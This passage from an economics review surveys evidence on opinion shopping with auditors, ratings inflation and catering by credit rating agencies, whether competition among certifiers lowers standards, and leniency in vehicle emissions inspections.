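The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports on a published study by Choi and colleagues of about 3,560 distressed companies. The study classes 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the other companies. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others.

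These gaps probably overstate what shopping achieves. A company counts as a shopper if it made the choice that, according to the model, was more likely to bring a clean opinion. For many companies, that meant keeping the auditor that gave them one last year, and those companies were more likely to get a clean opinion anyway. Comparing shoppers that changed auditors with shoppers that stayed is more informative. Those that changed were more likely to have misstated their accounts, while those that stayed were no more likely to restate than companies that hadn't shopped. If shopping only meant finding an auditor with a sounder view, misstatements shouldn't rise after the change.

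DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, looked at accounting estimates instead of audit opinions. A company has to estimate, for example, how long its machines will last or how many customers won't pay, and it can raise its reported profit by changing an estimate. Across 1,809 auditor changes between 2004 and 2015, companies made discretionary, profit-raising revisions in 2% of company-years in the three years before a change and about 4.5% in the three years after.

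To check whether a new auditor just prompts a company to review all its estimates, DeFond and colleagues ran the same test on revisions that lowered profit or that outsiders had forced, for instance by settling a lawsuit. They found no significant increase. Companies that made the profit-raising revisions after changing auditors were also more likely to correct their earnings downwards later. These results are probably the best evidence that some auditor changes lead to worse accounts, because they don't depend on estimating an opinion that no auditor gave.

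The journal version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors* (2025), adds that managers were more likely to dismiss an auditor when switching auditors raised the chance of upward revisions to profit. It also reports that strong corporate governance and a good new auditor made such shopping harder.

Even so, a new auditor may have been fooled rather than willing to overlook a problem. DeFond and colleagues say they can't tell which. New auditors know less about a client than the ones they replace, and Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, concluded that changing auditors makes audit reports less accurate for that reason alone. An auditor that misses a problem because it doesn't yet know the client well hasn't lowered its standard, although investors are misled either way.

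### Changing the partner and keeping the firm

A client can also keep its accounting firm but try to change the partner who leads its audit. Companies in China disclose who that partner is, which allowed Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) to apply Lennox's method to individual partners in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* They found that companies got more favourable opinions by influencing the accounting firm's decision to replace a partner.

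Chen and colleagues also compared the partners' records and found that where a company's opinion improved after such a change, the incoming partner had been more inclined to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. Companies that shopped successfully had lower-quality earnings. Shopping was more likely to succeed when the client provided a large share of the accounting firm's income, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they reported that clients were more often able to replace the junior partner who ran the audit than the senior partner who reviewed it.

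The Chinese result doesn't hold everywhere. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners. In the United States, Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that companies that avoided a going-concern warning by moving to another office of the same accounting firm tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and to pick offices that seldom raised false alarms. They also had higher-quality earnings afterwards. These companies seem to have been escaping a mistaken warning, so a rule against all such moves would have stopped some useful ones.

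### Public disclosure and its limits

US companies that change auditors must promptly file a public notice, called an 8-K, that reports any disagreements with the departing auditor and any unfavourable opinions over the previous two years. When Lennox wrote, UK companies didn't have to tell the London Stock Exchange about a change. Lennox found opinion shopping in both countries, though the American rules may discourage some of it.

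The notices also often omit the reason for a dismissal. Only about a fifth of the companies in Lennox's US sample gave one.

The notice also discloses whether the audit committee approved the change. Committees approved 38% of the dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping and 65% of the others. A committee that took no part counts as not approving, but Lennox checked how often the committees had met and concluded that the gap came mainly from real objections. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that had objected. The data include only dismissals that went ahead, so they don't show how often committees block one.

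Sarbanes-Oxley gave audit committees direct responsibility for hiring auditors and required every committee member to be independent. According to the American Accounting Association, Choi and colleagues found that opinion shopping dropped sharply in 2004–2006 and then returned to its earlier level. Managers who influence who joins the committee may still get the auditor they want.

Investors react to the disclosures in these notices. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols in which share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement with its departing auditor. Choi and colleagues describe how investors openly worried about opinion shopping when the online retailer Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton in 2009 and soon afterwards replaced Grant Thornton with KPMG. But DeFond and colleagues found that companies making profit-raising revisions after a change of auditor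 had lower abnormal stock returns in the following years, which suggests that investors hadn't fully allowed for the problem at the time. They also found that these revisions were more common when the company had changed auditors in the last quarter of its financial year or after a disagreement. Both facts appear in the 8-K, so investors and regulators could start with those cases.

Disclosure of auditor changes does not affect a company that keeps a lenient auditor, because the company has no change to report. It also does not reveal whether an auditor softened its opinion after the client hinted that it might dismiss the auditor.

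## Relaxing the standard to win clients

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how a rating agency weighs the fee from a client who might leave against the damage to its reputation if investors catch it inflating a rating. Rating agencies also provide the best evidence on whether certifiers relax their standards to win clients, because many of the securities they rated before 2008 performed badly and researchers could compare the ratings with the agencies' own calculations.

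### When inflating a rating pays

In the model, half of all investments are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability p. An agency can find out which kind an investment is, and it is right with probability e. A single agency and an issuer then go through these steps:

1. The agency announces its fee, φ.
2. It analyses the investment, privately reaches a finding and offers the issuer a rating of "good" or "bad".
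3. The issuer sees the rating and decides whether to buy and publish it. It pays only if it does. It then sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the published rating, if there is one, and decide how much to buy. Trusting investors take the rating at face value. Sophisticated ones understand the agency's incentives, though they don't know what it found.
5. The investment pays off or defaults. After a default, investors learn whether the agency had lied. If it had, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses its future profits, ρ.

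An issuer never buys a bad rating, since trusting investors will pay more for an investment with no rating than for one rated bad. An agency that finds a bad investment therefore earns nothing by saying so, while calling it good earns the fee. Investors catch the lie only if the investment really is bad, which has probability e, and then defaults, which has probability p. The agency inflates the rating if

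φ > e × p × ρ

Griffin and colleagues put the fee for rating a typical new CDO at about $500,000, based on S&P's 2007 price list. The other numbers in this table are invented, with e set at 90%.

| Income at stake | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Reputational loss needed to keep the agency honest |
|---|---|---|
| One fee, $500,000 | 20% | $2.8 million |
| One fee, $500,000 | 5% | $11.1 million |
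| Ten fees from one bank, $5 million | 5% | $111 million |

The second row represents a boom, when even bad investments seldom default, so the agency is unlikely to be caught inflating a rating. In the third row, a bank threatens to take ten deals elsewhere unless the agency inflates the rating on one of them. The model therefore predicts more rating inflation during booms and for large or frequent clients.

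If an agency always gives a "good" rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it, so the issuer can profit only by selling to trusting investors at a high price. The more trusting investors there are, the more the issuer will pay for the rating. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers may take ratings at face value if their pay hardly depends on investment returns, or if regulation restricts them to highly rated securities.

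A large agency has far more than $111 million to lose. Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014 alone, so on these figures it should have been honest. But Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they call somewhat extreme. If investors recognised only one lie in ten, the loss needed in the third row would rise to $1.1 billion. Investors may also forgive an agency whose rivals made the same mistake.

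### Why two agencies can do worse than one

Suppose now that a second agency enters and that both are honest. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 investments, they would reach these findings:

| Findings | Good investments | Bad investments |
|---|---|---|
| Both agencies say "good" | 405 | 5 |
| The agencies disagree | 90 | 90 |
| Both agencies say "bad" | 5 | 405 |

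In the 820 cases where the two agencies agree, adding the second doesn't change who buys what. In the other 180, the issuer publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. Trusting investors buy heavily because they think the investment is 90% likely to be good, but the true chance is 50%. Sophisticated investors realise that a single good rating means a hidden bad one. They don't buy at the price the issuer sets for trusting investors, although a smaller purchase at a fair price would have been worthwhile.

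With only the first agency, half of those 180 investments would have had no good rating to publish, and trusting investors would have bought less of them. The other half would have been rated good, and both trusting and sophisticated investors would have bought them. Two honest agencies therefore produce a worse outcome than one, even though together they have more information.

This result comes from shopping for ratings; a second agency doesn't necessarily make each agency more willing to inflate its ratings. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so competing agencies charge lower fees and gain less from inflating, but they also have smaller future profits to protect. When Bolton and colleagues calculated those future profits in a two-period version of their model, they found that a single agency and a pair of agencies inflate under exactly the same condition. They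 also found that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, so the case against competition depends on the single agency being honest. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) use a different model in *Credit Rating and Competition* and find that competing agencies are more prone to inflate than a monopoly.

Up-front fees like those in Cuomo's agreement would stop the inflation in this model, but Bolton and colleagues warn that an agency that has already been paid may do as little analysis as it can get away with. Someone would therefore have to check the quality of its work.

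### Ratings above the agency's own model

Losses on a CDO fall on its bottom layer first. The top layer can be rated AAA if the layers beneath it are thick enough to absorb very heavy losses, and an agency's model estimates how thick they need to be. Banks wanted the AAA layer to be as large as possible because investors accepted the lowest yields on it.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA layers of 916 CDOs with what one leading agency's main model would have allowed, and found that the agency often allowed more. In the 2009 version, which covers CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they reported that 84% of the adjustments to the model's result were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to a deal's AAA share. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual share was only 0.49.

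The agency added the most to the AAA layers of CDOs whose layers were smallest under its model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be rated AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew roughly what the model would allow before they asked for a rating.

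An analyst might have good reason to go beyond a model, for example if a CDO has an unusually good manager or insurance against some of its losses. But Griffin and Tang found that manager experience, insurance and other protections didn't explain the adjustments. The agency also later downgraded the deals with larger adjustments more severely. If the adjustments had reflected useful information, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

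Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, one grade lower. Taking both kinds of leniency into account, the average AAA layer had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches below AAA.

These results show that the agency was lenient by its own standards, but not that competition was the reason, since an agency with no rivals might also have stretched its model to bring in more deals.

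### Matching a more lenient rival

Griffin and colleagues tested the role of competition by comparing Moody's with S&P. Both agencies rated most CDOs. Of the capital that both rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% received AAA from both. This much agreement needs an explanation, because the two agencies' assumptions about the same loans differed widely.

Investors apparently took a second AAA rating as a sign of safety. They demanded yields about 0.04 to 0.05 of a percentage point higher on CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies. Griffin and colleagues value the smaller figure at about $1.5 million for a typical deal, or three times the fee for a second rating. But the odds of a formal default were about 60% lower for the single-rated CDOs, even after allowing for the yield at issuance, so shopping alone can't explain the ratings. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and they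 may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways, so Griffin and colleagues relied more on a second test.

For the 716 CDOs whose assumptions they had obtained, the researchers estimated how large an AAA layer each agency's model would have allowed. They then checked whether an agency exceeded its own model's limit by more when its rival's model was more generous. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P approved about 7 points more than its own model allowed. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more than Moody's, Moody's exceeded its own model by 3.5 points. Both agencies had fixed their methods before they saw the deals, so neither could have chosen its method to suit a particular client.

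Pressure to match a lenient rival can't explain all of the S&P result, because S&P's final ratings also moved towards Moody's model when S&P's own model was the more generous. Griffin and colleagues think banks may have designed more of their deals around Moody's model, and the final AAA layers were closer to it on average. S&P might also have had information outside its model that was consistent with Moody's view.

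The later downgrades are hard to reconcile with the second explanation, that the adjustments were honest. For both S&P and Moody's, larger upward adjustments predicted larger downgrades. The agency that had at first judged a CDO's loans to be riskier later downgraded that CDO further than the other did. After the crisis began, the agencies seem to have returned to the opinions they held before they agreed on a rating. This is some of the strongest evidence of catering in any certification market.

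### Better ratings for better clients

If agencies cater to clients, they should cater most to those whose business matters most to them. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) studied mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans that banks sell to investors in layers. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of the study, large issuers received more favourable ratings than small ones, and the large issuers' securities later performed worse. Large issuers also had to offer higher yields, so some investors seem to have suspected that their ratings were generous.

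Large banks differ from small ones in many ways, including the loans they can obtain. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, partly addressed this problem by measuring how much business each bank gave each agency. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. This let them control for anything about a bank that stayed the same whichever agency it hired, such as its general reputation or skill.

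Their main sample has 672 deals, 620 of them European, and 1,404 observations, one for each agency's ratings of a deal. To summarize an agency's ratings of a deal, they converted each layer's rating into the average yield investors demanded for that rating and weighted the layers by size. They also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and other protections. When a bank and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, the yield implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average.

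The favours were larger for complicated deals with many layers, and during the boom of 2004–2006, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts. All three agencies granted them, but S&P and Fitch tended to be the most generous to their main clients.

The link between business and ratings could also run the other way, since a bank might send more deals to an agency that sincerely takes a more favourable view of them. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Faltin-Traeger in which repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favourable early rating. Such shopping would produce some of the same pattern as catering, and Efing and Hau's comparison can't fully separate the two. Their results for boom years and complicated deals fit either explanation fairly well.

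### Payments for other services

Agencies also sell advice, for example on how a merger would affect a company's rating or how to manage risk. Fitch's chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, warned in 2001 that once an agency has promised a company a AAA rating, it will find it harder to change its mind.

In 2010, India began requiring rating agencies to disclose what issuers paid them for services other than ratings. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures to compare two agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year, when only one of them was also selling it other services. That agency rated the company 0.3 of a notch higher on average. The gap grew with the amount paid and was especially large near thresholds such as the line between investment grade and junk.

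Baghai and Becker found that companies that bought advice from a rating agency defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and that their default rate rose with the amount they paid. If the agency had good reason to rate these companies higher, because it knew them better or because its advice had made them safer, they should have defaulted no more often than the others. This finding is the best answer in the literature to the objection that favoured clients are just better clients.

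An average of 0.3 of a notch is small, but the true effect may be larger. The agencies knew that the payments would become public, which may have made them more careful. A client might also get a favour one year in return for business in another, which a comparison within a single year would partly miss. The agencies sold these services through separate subsidiaries, so the usual internal barrier between ratings and sales didn't prevent this effect.

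More recent work finds similar favours in the United States. Some company loans carry an interest rate that rises when the borrower's rating falls. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) finds that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade a borrower when doing so would raise its interest costs, especially if it is one of their most profitable clients. Settlements between the agencies and the US government didn't stop this. The banks that made the loans charged extra for the conflict of interest and more often sold the loans most affected by it. Investors who later bought the loans allowed for it less, much like the trusting investors in the model.

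### What people at the agencies said

In a 2007 memorandum quoted in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014), Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, wrote that competition in some parts of the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hire the agency that requires the least protection against losses for its top rating. He warned that unchecked competition of this kind could endanger the whole financial system. Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, later told Congress that the drive for market share had made the agencies willing participants in ratings shopping.

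The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, claiming that the agency's business relationships had influenced its ratings. S&P settled the case in 2015 for $1.375 billion. Efing and Hau quote a July 2004 memorandum from the complaint. The memorandum gave S&P's "client value managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions about rating criteria. If commercial staff helped to soften the criteria, the leniency would already be in the model's output, and a comparison of ratings with that output would miss it.

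Documents alone are weaker evidence than the statistics. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. This seemed correct to Griffin and Tang at the time, since the SEC had gone through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best-known of these, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

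### Bad models and the housing crash

Before the crisis, the agencies typically gave their top rating to 80–95% of a security backed by riskier American mortgages, which made these securities attractive to investors around the world. They later downgraded those issued from 2005 onwards by an average of 3 to 10 notches, depending on the year. The damage spread to CDOs because many held mortgage bonds and the agencies used those bonds' ratings to rate the CDOs. Banks then took large write-downs.

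The agencies blame an unprecedented fall in house prices that almost nobody expected. Sharma said that S&P had relied on data going back to the Great Depression and had allowed for some decline, but not for one so steep. Moody's pointed out that it had raised its estimates of losses on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, and had warned about falling lending standards. If this account is right, the agencies made an honest mistake that most of the market shared.

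Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, tested how well ratings reflected risk in 3,144 mortgage deals, nearly 90% of those issued from 2001 to 2007. The ratings contained useful information, since deals with smaller AAA layers generally had more defaults. For loans of a given riskiness, the agencies became stricter until 2004 and then more lenient from early 2005 to mid-2007. New loans became riskier in that later period, but the share of each deal with a high rating stayed about the same.

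The timing fits catering, because standards fell when the most deals, and so the most fees, were on offer. It also fits a rating model that failed to keep up with a changing market. Another of their findings favours the second explanation. Throughout the period, including years before the boom peaked, deals with many loans to borrowers who hadn't documented their income did worse than their ratings implied, as we would expect if agencies simply didn't know how to assess such loans. Ashcraft and colleagues consider their results inconclusive about incentives.

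A shared error about housing probably explains much of the size of the losses and why they came all at once. Even an honest agency that underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices would have given AAA ratings to many securities that failed. But a bad model can't explain why an agency departed from that model, usually upward, or why it departed further when its rival's model produced more favorable results. A shared error also can't explain why ratings in Efing and Hau's mostly European sample varied with the business a particular bank gave a particular agency. The Indian results are unrelated to American housing, and they compare ratings of the same company in the same year.

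The two explanations can also reinforce each other. An agency that believes house prices won't fall expects few defaults even among weak deals. Its estimate of p in the inequality is therefore low, and it sees little risk in inflating a client's rating. Honest optimism about housing could have made the agencies more willing to do so.

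## What happens when more certifiers enter

Researchers have found some markets where new certifiers attracted clients by being more lenient than established ones, and at least one where the newcomer was stricter. Policymakers have mostly assumed that new certifiers will raise standards. In 2006 the US Congress made it easier for new rating agencies to get official recognition, and European rules encourage issuers to hire at least one agency with no more than 10% of the market. Raymond McDaniel of Moody's had warned the SEC in 2002 that new agencies tend to attract issuers by offering higher ratings than established ones, though Moody's had an obvious interest in saying so.

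### Why a new certifier might raise standards

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that measures quality perfectly and then decides how much to tell buyers. Suppose sellers' goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and a single certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers will pay $50, the average value, for a certified good. They will pay nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume only the seller of a worthless good would go without a certificate. Every seller will therefore pay up to $50 for a certificate that tells buyers nothing. The certifier has no reason to reveal more, because it charges everyone the same fee. That fee can't exceed what the certificate is worth to the worst seller who buys it, and exact reports would make it worthless to that seller.

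A second certifier can end this arrangement by offering to report exact quality for a lower fee. The owner of a $90 good, who kept almost nothing after paying the first certifier, would now keep most of the $90. Sellers of the best goods switch first and the others follow in turn, as in the textbook argument for voluntary disclosure. Competition leads to full disclosure and fees of zero, according to the summary of Lizzeri's result in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012).

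Lizzeri's certifiers can be vague, but they can't lie. So the model shows how competition cures vagueness, and it leaves out catering altogether.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, come closer to the usual worry, because their sellers pick the friendliest certifier they can get away with. The limit is that the certificate still has to convince buyers. Suppose buyers will buy only if approved goods average at least 70 on some quality scale, and nobody, including the seller, knows the quality in advance. Each certifier approves everything above its own pass mark, and buyers know what the pass mark is. With invented numbers:

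| Quality that buyers think possible before certification | Lowest pass mark that convinces them |
|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | 60 |
| 0 to 100 | 40 |
| 0 to 120 | 20 |

The seller with the weakest case needs the strictest certifier. A pass mark of 20 would be useless to the seller in the middle row, because goods that passed would average only 60.

In this model, new certifiers can lower standards, but only to a floor. If the one existing certifier has a pass mark of 60, a newcomer at 40 will take the middle seller's business, but one at 20 will not. The floor exists because buyers know the pass marks and would bear the loss from a bad purchase. That reason does not apply to emissions tests, because a motorist who needs a certificate has no such buyer to convince.

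### A stricter newcomer in insurance ratings

A.M. Best was almost the only agency rating American insurers for decades, until S&P began competing with it in the late 1980s. S&P had issued full ratings on 25 property-liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the decade.

Doherty and colleagues expected S&P to be stricter than A.M. Best. Their model keeps Lizzeri's honest certifiers but assumes that buyers will pay extra for greater certainty about quality. A lone agency then sorts sellers into several broad grades, as real agencies do, and the better sellers in each grade lose out because buyers treat them as average for the grade. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to insurers scoring from 60 to 100, so that they average 80. If S&P gives an A only above 85, an insurer scoring 95 will pay for a second rating that puts it in a group averaging more than 92. If S&P's A covered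 the same range as A.M. Best's, the second rating would give buyers no new information.

To test this, Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. An insurer had to be safer to get a given grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best. They also separated S&P's standards from insurers' decisions about whether to seek its rating, and found that the insurers that sought one were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best responded to the competition by disclosing more.

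Insurance differs from many certification markets in ways that help to explain this. Companies buying cover want to know whether the insurer will be able to pay, and brokers often won't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A-minus. S&P's rating was also more often an addition to A.M. Best's than a replacement for it. In 2000 A.M. Best still rated 94.7% of insurers, compared with 27.5% for S&P, and an insurer that already has one rating has little use for a second that is easier to get.

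### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied another newcomer, Fitch, and reached the opposite conclusion. Fitch dates from 1913 but was much smaller than S&P and Moody's until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. A merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000 made it a serious competitor. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

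Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and the study depends on this. These are some of its average shares of bond ratings:

| Industry | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 17% | 42% |
| Construction | 8% | 28% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% |
| Utilities | 29% | 34% |
| Air, water, truck and pipeline transport | 12% | 15% |

Becker and Milbourn calculated these shares from about 1.1 million bond ratings in 24 industries. They then tested whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch had gained more market share, after allowing for market-wide trends and lasting differences between industries.

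When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) higher, S&P's ratings of firms were 0.19 of a notch higher on average, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a notch. Comparing each firm only with itself over time, and controlling for its accounts, cut this to one firm in nine and weakened the statistical evidence. For individual bonds, the figure was about one bond in 17. Heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating, benefited more than others.

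Ratings also told investors less. Bonds with better ratings normally have lower yields, and this link was about a third weaker when Fitch's share was 31% than when it was 13%. (A quarter of the industry-years in the sample had a share above 31%, and a quarter had one below 13%.)

Becker and Milbourn found the largest effect when they tested how well S&P's ratings of firms predicted defaults. When Fitch's share was 13%, firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. At 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. But defaults are rare, and the researchers could match only 186 of them to accounts from three years earlier. Of those, 40 were by investment-grade firms. The effect was smaller when they used the whole rating scale. A B-plus firm's likelihood of default fell from 2.4 times that of a BBB firm to 1.5 times.

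The loss of information matters more than the rise in ratings. If every rating had gone up by half a notch, an informed investor could have corrected for it, but nobody can recover a distinction that the agency has stopped making.

Becker and Milbourn considered several explanations other than leniency, including shopping. S&P and Moody's had a policy of rating essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer paid, so issuers couldn't easily get rid of a harsh rating. Kronlund's evidence that some firms avoided a harsh agency suggests the policy had gaps. Still, S&P and Moody's rated the bonds that Fitch also rated about 0.09 of a notch lower. Disappointed issuers seem to have turned to Fitch, which on its own would make the older agencies look harsher where Fitch was strong.

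Fitch's market share had no clear relation to borrowing, profits or the number of ratings issued, which suggests that Fitch hadn't simply grown in booming industries. Accounting ratios also predicted default about as well where Fitch's share was high as where it was low, which suggests that it hadn't simply grown where default was hard to predict.

### Did Fitch cause the change?

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects.

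The disagreement arises because the measure of competition, Fitch's share, is the same for every firm in an industry in a given year. The analysis therefore can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that changes in that industry at the same time. If construction companies became safer in ways their accounts didn't show while Fitch was winning construction clients for unrelated reasons, S&P would be right to raise its ratings, but the analysis would wrongly attribute the increase to competition from Fitch. Becker and Milbourn's controls for lasting differences between industries wouldn't account for this temporary change.

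The choice of industries in the sample also matters. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) report in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* that the reply also excluded regulated firms, which usually means financial companies and utilities. Fitch started with a large market share in both industries and gained little, so they serve partly as the comparison group for industries where it grew quickly. If ratings of banks or utilities were falling for unrelated reasons, ratings in other industries would look inflated by comparison.

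Becker and Milbourn had anticipated part of this objection. They replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its 1995 share in each industry and the assumption that every industry would reach the same level, 35.5%, by 2006. Events after 1995 therefore could not affect the differences between industries in the prediction. The estimated effect on ratings was larger with the predicted share than with the actual one.

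But the prediction is in effect a steeper trend line for industries where Fitch started small, so any other trend those industries shared would distort it in the same way. Becker and Milbourn advise against reading much into the size of these estimates.

Becker and Milbourn's comparison of indebted firms with others is a better answer. It compares firms in the same industry and year, so a change that affected all construction companies equally can't explain why the indebted ones gained more, though a change that helped indebted companies most could. The result on defaults is more fragile. When Becker and Milbourn let the link between ratings and default differ by industry and year, the estimated effect of competition fell by about half and was only marginally significant.

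So the American evidence makes some ratings inflation plausible, probably a fraction of a notch, but doesn't establish it. The review *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) treats the question as open for corporate bonds.

### Evidence from other countries

Rating agencies' market shares vary more across countries than across American industries, which makes any effect on ratings easier to detect. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied S&P's ratings of 3,714 non-financial firms in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. When S&P's share in a region was one standard deviation higher, its ratings were about 0.6 of a notch lower in the United States and 1.3 notches lower elsewhere.

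They also used the SEC's 2007 recognition of a local agency in Japan, the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), as a test. The recognition came from a change in American law unrelated to how strictly agencies were rating Japanese firms. Afterward, the global agencies' ratings of Japanese firms became more generous than their ratings of other firms in the region. Figures in HKUST's *market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023), a university summary of the research, cast some doubt on this test. S&P's share in Japan had already peaked in 2004, and JCR's share fell from about 70% to 60% after it won recognition.

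A stricter rating isn't always more accurate. Hung and colleagues found that, after allowing for firms' finances, ratings of American firms fell by 2.6 notches over the period, while default rates also fell. Firms with lower ratings than their finances predicted went on to borrow less. When a rival arrives, some of the apparent fall in standards could be a dominant agency giving up excessive caution, which is why Becker and Milbourn's evidence on default is so important to their case.

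The effect also seems to depend on which certifier enters. Vu and colleagues examined ratings of 132 governments between 2000 and 2016. When Fitch's share in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were 1.6 notches higher on average and S&P's were 1 notch higher. When the smaller Canadian agency DBRS gained share, the larger agencies became stricter, even though DBRS's own ratings were about 0.3 of a notch more generous than theirs. Vu and colleagues offer a reasonable but speculative explanation, that the big agencies saw Fitch as a rival worth matching but preferred to undermine DBRS's credibility by looking stricter in comparison.

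Bae, Driss and Roberts (2019), in *Does competition affect ratings quality?*, found that DBRS, the smaller agency, issued more favourable and less informative ratings of Canadian corporate bonds as competition from S&P increased. An agency with a modest reputation has less to lose by being lenient, and losing clients to a larger rival may threaten its survival.

### Commercial mortgage securities

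For structured products, the evidence points more consistently to lower standards when competition increases. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, studied securities backed by loans on offices, shops and other commercial buildings. According to Vu and colleagues' summary, Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings in response to the threat from Fitch. The effect was strongest when Fitch was newly established and had a small market share, and it faded later. A certifier may therefore react more to the prospect of losing clients than to the number it has already lost, so a study that measures competition by market share could miss some of the reaction.

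Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied the same kind of security after the financial crisis. Both the newcomer and the established agencies loosened their standards to attract business, even though investors by then had good reason to distrust generous ratings.

Bae, Driss and Roberts's review offers two reasons why ratings inflation might be worse for structured products than for corporate bonds. Structured products are harder for investors to understand, so inflated ratings are harder to spot. A few large banks also bring most of the deals, while corporate bonds come from many separate companies, none of which matters much to an agency.

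There are now similar worries about ratings of private credit, meaning loans by investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports fears that these ratings are systematically inflated, following the collapse of the American car lender Tricolor, although the agency KBRA had put Tricolor on watch for a downgrade beforehand. We can't tell from one failure whether competition among agencies is to blame.

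### Garages and test stations

Vehicle inspection is a simpler case, because nearly every customer wants a pass and nobody pays more for a car that passed a strict test. Hubbard concluded in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998) that private inspectors in California tended to help cars pass. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), he found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also favoured stations with low failure rates, so leniency could attract new customers as well.

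Hubbard's second study was mainly about a different danger, that a garage that also does repairs can profit by failing a sound car and charging to fix it. The risk of losing customers after a failure discourages this, but it also makes garages reluctant to fail cars that really do pollute. More competition should therefore reduce both wrongful and correct failures, and pass rates alone can't show how much of the change comes from passing cars that should fail.

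Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages also appeared to use leniency to establish themselves, much as McDaniel said new rating agencies would. Bennett and colleagues argue that New York's fixed test price makes leniency an especially tempting way to compete.

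Sweden ended a state-controlled monopoly on vehicle inspection in 2010 and let companies set their own prices. Inspection companies there must be independent of the repair trade, so they have no repair work to protect and no reason to invent faults. Habte and Holm still found the effect named in their title, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*. Customers' wish for a pass seems to be enough to make competing inspectors lenient, even without fixed prices or repair income.

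### Concentration among auditors

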